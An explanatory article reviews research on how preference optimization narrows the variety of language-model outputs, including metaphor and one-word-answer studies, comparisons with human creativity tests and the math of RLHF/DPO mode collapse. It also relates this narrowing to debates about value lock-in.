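# Homogenization of Taste under Preference Optimization as a Case of Value Lock-in

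## What are taste homogenization and value lock-in?

Taste homogenization is a fall in the variety of what a group of people likes and, by extension, of what it writes, draws or designs. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values is dominant, persists for a very long time and resists correction. Both are concerns with generators, the AI models that produce text or images on request. Developers train these models to produce what people prefer, many people use the same few models, and several studies have found that the models' outputs resemble one another in style and ideas. Some researchers suspect that a feedback loop, in which models learn from people and people learn from models, could entrench whatever views circulate in it.

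The resemblance is easy to see when a request has no right answer. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" to 15 language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each. They then had a language model label each reply by what it compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 replies (80.5%), a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in about 16% and a weaver in about 14%. Fire appeared in 6%, and money, trains and glaciers in roughly 3% or 4% each.

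The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several images. In 132 replies, the model offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 replies with a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%. Candles, books, tides and shadows appeared occasionally, and another 23 images in fewer than seven replies each.

Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so these figures show more homogeneity than an average topic would. They also lack a human comparison. Perhaps 750 people would compare time to a river nearly as often, but nobody has yet given a matched group of people the same request. Any claim that outputs are homogeneous needs a comparison, whether with people, with an earlier year or with the same model earlier in its training.

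### How developers make a generator

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict a character, word or string of text from the text around it. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the line "Write a metaphor about time", a base model may produce a metaphor or more questions from a school worksheet, since such lines often appear in worksheets.

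Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors may write the examples, or the developer may take them from another model.

An example shows the model one acceptable answer but not which of two acceptable answers people prefer, so developers also collect preference data. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best. The rater may be a contractor with a page of guidelines, a user of the product, or a second AI model standing in for human judges.

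Preference optimization means training a model on such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts as a single number how much raters will like an output. The generator then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the model it started from. Without this penalty, the generator tends to drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while also keeping the generator close to the starting model. Developers of image generators can use the same methods on pairs of pictures.

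Both methods usually train one model on many raters' choices, so a rater who likes the pickpocket and a rater who likes the river are training the same model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that today's language models mostly optimize for all users collectively, whereas recommender systems fit their suggestions to each user separately.

The river image could have entered at any of these stages. It was a common image for time long before computers, so it will have appeared often in the base model's training data. The writers of example answers may have used it, raters may have liked it, and optimization may have turned a mild preference for it into near-certain use. We cannot distinguish these explanations by counting finished replies.

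### Four things called homogenization

Taste here means a tendency to like some styles, forms and ideas more than others where there is no correct answer. Writers on AI use "homogenization" for changes in taste and for three other things.

Two of them concern models alone. One model can repeat itself, and different models can give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately in *Artificial Hivemind*. A reader bored with one model's favorite metaphor could switch to another model, but if all 15 available models compared time to a river, switching would achieve little, and so would combining several models in one product. Similarity also depends on whether one compares wording or ideas, since 15 models might call time a river in 15 quite different sentences.

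The other two concern people. Users' work can become more similar, as when essays or advertisements written with a model's help resemble each other more than those written without it. What people like can also become more similar, so that they enjoy, choose and admire the same things even when they aren't using a model. Either change can easily happen without the other. A copywriter with ten minutes left may accept the river line and still think it dull. Someone who never writes with a model may read so much model-written prose that other prose begins to seem clumsy.

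Strictly speaking, taste homogenizes only when people come to like more similar things. To show this, researchers have to find out what people like at more than one point in time, because even very similar documents don't show that anyone's taste has changed.

### What value lock-in means

The term "value lock-in" is best known from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). As quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill defines it as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist "for an extremely long time". The book compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. One of its examples is China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the Song dynasty, ideological change was still possible but much harder.

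In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how plastic a society is, and so cannot show that the present is especially plastic. Schliesser adds that technology does not inherently homogenize, since the invention of writing multiplied the ideas in circulation. The complaint about measurement is fair, and it partly explains the interest in taste, because metaphors and prose styles leave records that researchers can count.

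MacAskill has since become less comfortable with the term "lock-in". *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) points out that it suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty about what values powerful actors will hold. Before global value lock-in, these actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt one from outside it. Under this definition, there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of chance and choice. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Value lock-in* uses a stricter definition, which requires that the values steering the long-term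 future "can no longer be altered".

Writers on technology also use the term "lock in" in a more modest sense. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) says that artifacts can "lock in" values, without formally defining the term, and gives two physical examples. Robert Moses's low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighborhoods to affluent public spaces, and Baron Haussmann's wide boulevards in Paris made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. Such designs make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, whatever the people who live with them believe. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore advise thinking about values early, before path-dependence sets in and past choices narrow later ones.

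Bender and colleagues earlier used the term "value-lock" specifically for language models. Social movements change how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's coverage of police shootings of Black people grew too, and editors went back to earlier incidents. A model trained on text written before such a shift "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Bender and colleagues expected the lag to last because full retraining looked too expensive to repeat often. Value-lock is a weaker condition than MacAskill's lock-in, because retraining on newer, well-chosen text would end it.

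Qiu and colleagues come closest to combining the two traditions. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs reaches "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. They add that beliefs that people and models have reinforced in each other are "hard to change with opposing evidence". They also treat the danger as current, as does *ProgressGym* (2024), a project on training AI systems to follow moral progress. MacAskill's main scenarios, by contrast, require much more capable AI.

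Taken together, these sources yield three conditions: dominance, persistence and resistance to correction.

Dominance means that one set of values, or one taste, has displaced most alternatives across a population. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reserves the term "value lock-in" for whole societies and uses "reward lock-in" when an AI system holds a single person to one set of preferences. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), lock-in may be harder for a population to escape than for an individual, especially where a few highly connected people influence many others.

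Persistence alone is too loose a test for lock-in. *What is lock in*, a post by the research group Formation Research, counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and by that standard the Great Wall of China qualifies. Authors also differ over how long a feature must last. MacAskill has in mind a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime. Today's kind of chatbot reached the general public in late 2022, so no observation of taste under its influence can cover anywhere near that long. Four years of data might still show whether a narrowing of taste fades when nobody works to maintain it.

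Unlike popularity, lock-in resists correction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes values so entrenched that they are "resistant to change", and *ProgressGym* cites the abolition of slavery as an example of a correction that saved societies from entrenched values. This condition has to be adapted for taste, because no evidence could prove that the river is the wrong metaphor. A workable substitute is whether people who want something else can get it by wording the request differently, choosing another model or persuading a developer to train differently.

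The three conditions require different evidence. Qiu and colleagues use loss of diversity as their observable measure of lock-in. But loss of diversity alone is evidence only of dominance, since even a passing fashion for short sentences would reduce diversity.

### From a repeated metaphor to a lasting value

Getting from a run of river metaphors to the lock-in of values takes seven separate claims.

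1. Outputs narrow. Generators give less varied answers to open-ended requests than a fair comparison would lead one to expect.
2. Preference training causes the narrowing. If web text or example answers cause it instead, the outputs are just as alike, but changing how raters judge would not help much.
3. The preferences belong to some people more than to others. Lock-in could happen without this, since a whole population can settle on a taste that it shares. What the claim decides is whether anyone has imposed a taste on anyone else.
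4. Users follow. Their own work, and then their liking, moves toward what the models produce.
5. Later models learn from those users, which closes the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues have a formal model of the conditions under which such a loop fixes a false belief; whether real training data carry the effect is an empirical matter.
6. The result lasts, even though some people would like to undo it and try.
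7. Values behave as taste does. Friedman and Hendry, whom Gabriel and Ghazavi cite, define value as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics. Few people care about a metaphor in that way, and they may defend a moral conviction much harder than a turn of phrase.

Discussions of the subject often go from the first of these claims to a later one without addressing those in between. Jiang and colleagues, for example, introduce their study with concerns about the long-term homogenization of human thought, but they measure the similarity of models' outputs, annotators' ratings of those outputs, and how well automated judges match those ratings. These measurements don't show whether readers are coming to think alike, which would require studying the readers.

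## How alike are the answers that language models give to open-ended requests?

Testing whether language models give unusually similar answers requires a measure of similarity and a baseline, and researchers have argued about both.

Most of these studies measure embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of at least several hundred numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Some studies report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. A computer can compare millions of pairs this way, far more than anyone could read. But we can't tell from the score whether two texts share an idea, a subject or only a way of talking.

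### The Artificial Hivemind study

To get requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and chatbots. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the queries that allow many good answers. The resulting set of about 26,000 queries makes up the Infinity-Chat dataset, which also contains human ratings of some answers. For the similarity tests, they chose 100 queries and had people check that each was open-ended. They ran more than 70 models and discussed 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that make the choice of words quite random.

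They first measured how much each model repeats itself by averaging the similarity of all pairs among its 50 answers to each query. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query combinations. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models were at the top of that range, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 81%. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they have the same developer.

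Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, whereas all would have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025, as KQED reported. Its best-known illustration plots the answers of 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. According to the paper, the answers form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

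### What counts as a high score?

Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the basic measurement. In their own set of metaphor answers, mostly from newer models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result. They object that nobody can tell whether 0.8 is high without a suitable comparison, and that answers to unrelated queries are a poor one.

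One of their examples pairs a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These texts share no subject, vocabulary or format. Two people's answers to the same question would score far higher on similarity simply because they share a subject.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and found pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. For each of 15 prompts, a language model labeled the main idea of 100 answers, and the researchers paired answers with different labels.

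The median similarity was 0.723 with the grouping method and 0.703 with the labels. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 32% scored above 0.8 with the grouping method and 20% with the labels. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

Some similarity remains after this correction. In the Hivemind study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the models repeat ideas more than the shared prompt alone would explain. The correction may also be too large, because models wrote the different-idea pairs too, and if all models share a style, it will have raised those scores as well. Measuring this effect would require human answers.

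The description of the time metaphors as two clusters has less support. A flat plot shows only two of an embedding's many dimensions, and in the new data those two captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked for clusters using many more dimensions, they found between four and several dozen per topic, and the statistical test they relied on most never gave two as the result. They also labeled what each metaphor compared time to, and those labels don't show two clusters either. In their own sample, a long tail of less common images follows the river's 80.5%. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, labeled the same way, they found a river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, one of many minor images, in 3.3%.

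The original description left out the rare alternatives and also understated how far one image dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an "effective number" of images, which is the number of equally common images that would give the same spread. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each image's share of all the images mentioned. Two equal clusters would give 2, but the answers in the new sample that settled on a single metaphor gave only 1.86. The rare alternatives matter for finding a remedy because a user may be able to draw them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt increased measured variety.

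They treat the eight-model result more tentatively. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. If each model's answers resembled only its own other answers, the expected number would be one. The observed eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what number 25 independent human writers would produce.

They also reject the conclusion that developers must change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues had reached that conclusion partly because min-p, the sampling method meant to increase variety, left most of the repetition in place. But one method's failure is weak evidence that others would fail, and Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier reanalyzed the human evaluations that min-p's developers ran and found no sign that it increases variety.

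Jiang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They write that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, that embeddings may miss some kinds of variety, and that they have not established what causes the similarity. Their list of limitations does not include the choice of unrelated answers as the comparison.

### Comparing models with people

Neither side of this dispute has a human comparison group. If you ask a hundred people to complete the phrase "as busy as a", most will probably say "bee", which doesn't show that they lack imagination. Models that produce "river" nine times in ten may likewise reflect people accurately. The worry about homogenization depends on whether models are more repetitive than people, because replacing human writing with equally repetitive machine writing would not reduce variety.

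Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left the results out. Anyone who repeats the experiment will face the same problem.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people using three standard creativity tests. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, which in this study was a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of pants. Forward Flow gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In an example from Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, "fire" leads to "candle", "wax", "hair", "comb" and "honey". The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

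Wenger and Kenett gave the tests to 22 models and 102 people, after removing 12 suspected bots from the human sample. Many of the models were closely related, so the main statistical comparison uses seven from separate developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Test | Language models | People |
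|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

People's answers varied more than the models' on all three tests, even though the average model was roughly as original as the average person. On Alternative Uses, the models scored 0.711 for originality and people scored 0.696. So a model can give a fairly unusual answer that most other models also give.

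People and models answered the same questions, so the shared subject raises similarity in both groups, and the objection about unrelated prompts doesn't apply here. A shared way of phrasing answers could still have made the models' answers look more alike, so Wenger and Kenett tried several versions of the instructions until the models' answers were about as long as people's. When they also compared only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, about half the original gap.

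When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be novel and bold, and promised them $200 for the highest score, the variety of the models' answers on Alternative Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Using models from different developers made little difference to variety. Five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models on the same larger set of objects.

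Some of the human participants may have used chatbots too. That would probably have made their answers more alike and the gap smaller, so chatbot use can't easily explain the result. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before language models were widespread. Their participants varied more than the earlier group on two of the tests and less on Alternative Uses. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports the same main finding.

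This is good evidence that models vary less than people on short creative exercises. Its main weakness is its narrow scope. The seven models date from 2024, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a short story or a wedding speech.

### Answers of a single word

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a painter, in a single word. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. Because two answers either match or don't, Parikh could compare them without embeddings or a similarity threshold.

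"Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the answers. Agreement was much weaker in others, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", was only 23% of the total. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%.

When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The word's frequency in ordinary English does not easily explain this, since it ranked only 113th by that measure among the 122 different words the models gave. Across all categories, the most common answer was also the one used most often in ordinary English in only 14 of 96 cases.

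The models also often agree on a second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. A user who rejects the first answer and tries another model may just get the most common alternative.

Parikh tested whether the one-word limit had created this agreement. Without the limit, "oak" still led with 95%. The limit did affect names, though: with it, models most often gave Picasso as a painter, but without it they most often gave Vincent van Gogh, whose name is usually written in more than one word.

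For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier psychological study. In 18 of them, the top answer had a larger share among models than among people. On average, it made up 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange made up 14% of people's fruit answers but only three of the models' 828.

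The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, whereas each model had to give one. This difference in procedure matters more in some categories than in others. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious typical member. Two-thirds of the students named the United States as a country, presumably because they lived there, while models almost never did. A more diverse group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

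Parikh's pool counts each model several times but each person once, which could also distort the comparison. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then received 75% of model votes and 34% of human votes. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Models differ in how often they give the same answers as other models. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the answer's share among all the other models' answers. Each additional point means that an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had by far the highest, at 5.30. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% matched no other model's. In a sample of 22 of these unique answers, 15 were valid, but others missed the category, such as "barometer" for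 a kind of weather. A measure of diversity alone does not distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones.

### Similar ideas in different words

The census deliberately leaves out style, which is a large part of taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures it, using 25 metrics that cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and habits such as how a reply opens and closes. (This is a different team from Qiu, He and colleagues, who wrote *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.)

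They first checked how well embedding similarity matches human judgment. Eight annotators rated how alike 90 pairs of answers were overall, in meaning, and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.606. For form, the correlation with embedding similarity was only 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, above the Hivemind study's threshold, but the annotators rated it 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 for form.

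Qiu, Hu and colleagues then compared 18 current models on 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers across all prompts. They combined these into a score:

N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

The score is 1 if switching models brings no more variety than asking the same model again, and 0 if answers from different models are as far apart as random ones. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model. This gives a score of 0.905, the highest of all 25 measures.

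That figure needs careful interpretation because the random answers mostly respond to unrelated prompts, the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Answers from different models were about 74% further apart in raw distance than answers from the same model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues themselves recommend using the score only to rank the measures.

The answers were most alike in overall meaning, followed by sentence-level content at 0.805. Shared wording, as measured by the standard BLEU metric, scored 0.341. The answers were least alike in their openings (0.115) and closings (0.101). Two models may therefore give much the same advice in recognizably different voices, with replies that differ in length, richness of vocabulary and how they end.

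### Are models growing more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether models' answers are converging over time, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different providers that came out at around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 Infinity-Chat queries, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

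Other measures complicate this result. Qiu, Hu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, which fits the trend that Patel and colleagues found. But sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, and differences in vocabulary and in the way replies end grew much more. Among the measures that changed significantly, 14 of 21 showed different models becoming less alike, while 17 of 22 showed answers from a single model becoming more alike.

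Parikh found no general trend in one-word answers either, after separating large models from small ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some of the newest Claude models became less so. None of these studies can isolate the effect of time, since newer models also differ in size and training. The evidence that models' answers are becoming more alike is mixed. It is strongest for the broad meaning of an answer and weak or absent for its details.

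### What survives the dispute

The best-supported finding is that models concentrate on a few ideas when a request is short and open-ended. The labeled metaphors and the one-word answers both show this without relying on embeddings. Both comparisons with people also show that models' answers are clearly less varied. One comparison depends on embeddings and the other uses an older student sample, but because these weaknesses are different, it is unlikely that both results are wrong in the same direction.

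The case for homogenization is weaker for longer answers to everyday requests. Models do repeat ideas more than the shared prompt requires, but nobody knows whether they do so more than people would. The figures of 71% to 82% can't be used to tell, because they reflect shared subject matter as well as shared ideas. They also don't justify calling models interchangeable, because the models' wording and manner differ so much. Switching to another model can help a lot when a user dislikes the first one's style, but it may help very little when they want a different idea.

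A matched experiment would help most. Researchers could give a sample of the Infinity-Chat queries to several hundred people, under supervision and without access to chatbots, and have judges compare the ideas in their answers with those in the models' answers. They would also need to recruit people from more than one country and language, because nearly all the evidence so far comes from requests in English. People who grew up with other metaphors for time might find the models' comparison of time to a river more or less familiar.

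## Why would optimizing for pooled preferences remove minority tastes?

Preference optimization is one suspected cause of the narrow range of answers that models give to short, open-ended requests, partly for a mathematical reason. Under the standard training objective, a style that a modest majority of raters prefers can end up in nearly all of a model's outputs, even if every rater answers honestly and the training works perfectly.

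### From choices to rewards

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in style, and 60% choose plain prose (style A) over ornate prose (style B). To turn such choices into rewards, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

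A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Two different groups of raters would produce the same 60–40 split in favor of plain prose. In one, 60% of raters always prefer plain prose and the rest always prefer ornate prose. In the other, every rater is nearly indifferent and picks plain prose 60% of the time. A reward model normally learns from the choices without a record of who made them, so it assigns the same rewards in both cases.

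### From rewards to outputs

The next stage of training looks for the output probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when every answer is as probable as it was before training, and it grows as the trained model's probabilities move further from the starting model's.

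At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

An answer's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO has the same optimum.

If plain and ornate prose start out equally likely, the final odds of plain prose are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, and plain prose makes up 60% of outputs, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and plain prose makes up about 98% of outputs.

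Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer y, its final probability is proportional to its starting probability, π₀(y), times p^(1/β). They report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows style A's share of outputs when both styles start equally likely.

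| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The penalty does little to protect ornate prose because dropping it causes little divergence. Going from an even split to 98% plain prose raises the average reward by about 0.20 and produces a divergence of about 0.61. At β = 1, the penalty outweighs the gain, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.06 and the gain is larger. Even removing ornate prose completely would produce a divergence of just 0.69.

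Small preferences can matter as much as strong ones if β is low enough. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, neither of which people strongly prefer. Human writers would keep using both, but an optimized model could choose the same one almost every time.

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. In another of their examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, 20% better access to education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If all four answers start out equally likely and the Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences, more than 99.99% of the outputs at β = 0.1 recommend a higher minimum wage. An earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

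### Is the narrowing built into the objective?

One might hope that better data or longer training would solve the problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often wouldn't, because the optimum itself is narrow. They work with the odds between any two answers:

ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

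If two answers start out equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities after optimization grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters splitting about 52.5 to 47.5. With that gap, the preferred answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and more than 10^43 times as likely at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used.

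When two answers earn the same reward, this kind of training doesn't change their relative odds. If one started out 15 times as likely as the other, it stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. A rare answer gains on a common one only if it earns a higher reward.

A rare answer that people like better can become the most likely one, but only if the penalty strength, β, is low enough. In one of the paper's simulations, a common answer gets a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, which starts out about a seventh as likely, gets 1.0. The two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 1, the common answer would still be about five times as likely as the rare one, while at β = 0.01 the common answer would almost disappear. Both answers remain common only in a fairly narrow range of β, where the penalty is weak enough to let the model move away from its starting preference but strong enough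 to keep the raters' favorite from taking over.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the form of the KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the penalty has two forms. Many researchers have blamed the usual "reverse" form, which has a reputation for concentrating on a single peak, while the "forward" form is supposed to cover them all. Switching to the forward form changes the formula for the optimum, but the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards and starting probabilities matter more. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the version published at ICLR, a leading AI conference, limits its claim of mode collapse to common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. "Designed to" is therefore a little too strong, since the same objective has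 varied optima at other settings.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the reward term. They study how probabilities change during training rather than their final values. In their simplified model, the size of an answer's update is its current probability times its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average. As long as some other answers are bad, two equally good answers both have a positive advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. The KL penalty only weakens this tendency. Their analysis helps explain how narrowing could arise without any difference in reward, although it applies most directly to training with no penalty.

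Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum, at which a model trained on 60 plain examples and 40 ornate ones would write ornate prose 40% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) confirm that the gap between a model's variety and that of the people who wrote its examples shrinks with more examples. They distinguish this gap from the effects of preference optimization, which persist however many preferences developers collect.

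### Typicality bias

The equal-reward result would be reassuring if raters gave equally good answers equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because people tend to favor familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to read seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias and add it to the reward:

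r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y) + noise

The first term is the answer's real usefulness. The second uses the probability that the starting model gives the answer as a stand-in for how typical it is, and α measures how much raters care about that. The noise is the same for all answers to a request, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

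Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so training raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a pickpocket in 40%, and both metaphors are equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. The odds of the river go from 1.5 to 1.5^6, or about 11.4, so the split becomes about 92/8. A mild preference for the familiar is enough to cause this shift, even if nobody thinks the pickpocket is a worse metaphor.

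To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

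They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the test doesn't hold quality constant, and better answers may be more probable. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, the judge was GPT-4 rather than a person.

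Even the HelpSteer estimate has this problem to some degree. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and the clearer one may be both more typical and more helpful. The measure of typicality is also a concern, because a high probability under a Llama base model could partly reflect a resemblance to Llama's writing rather than to familiar human prose. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favor the styles of particular language models, and the families it implicates include Llama, whose answers are common in public preference data.

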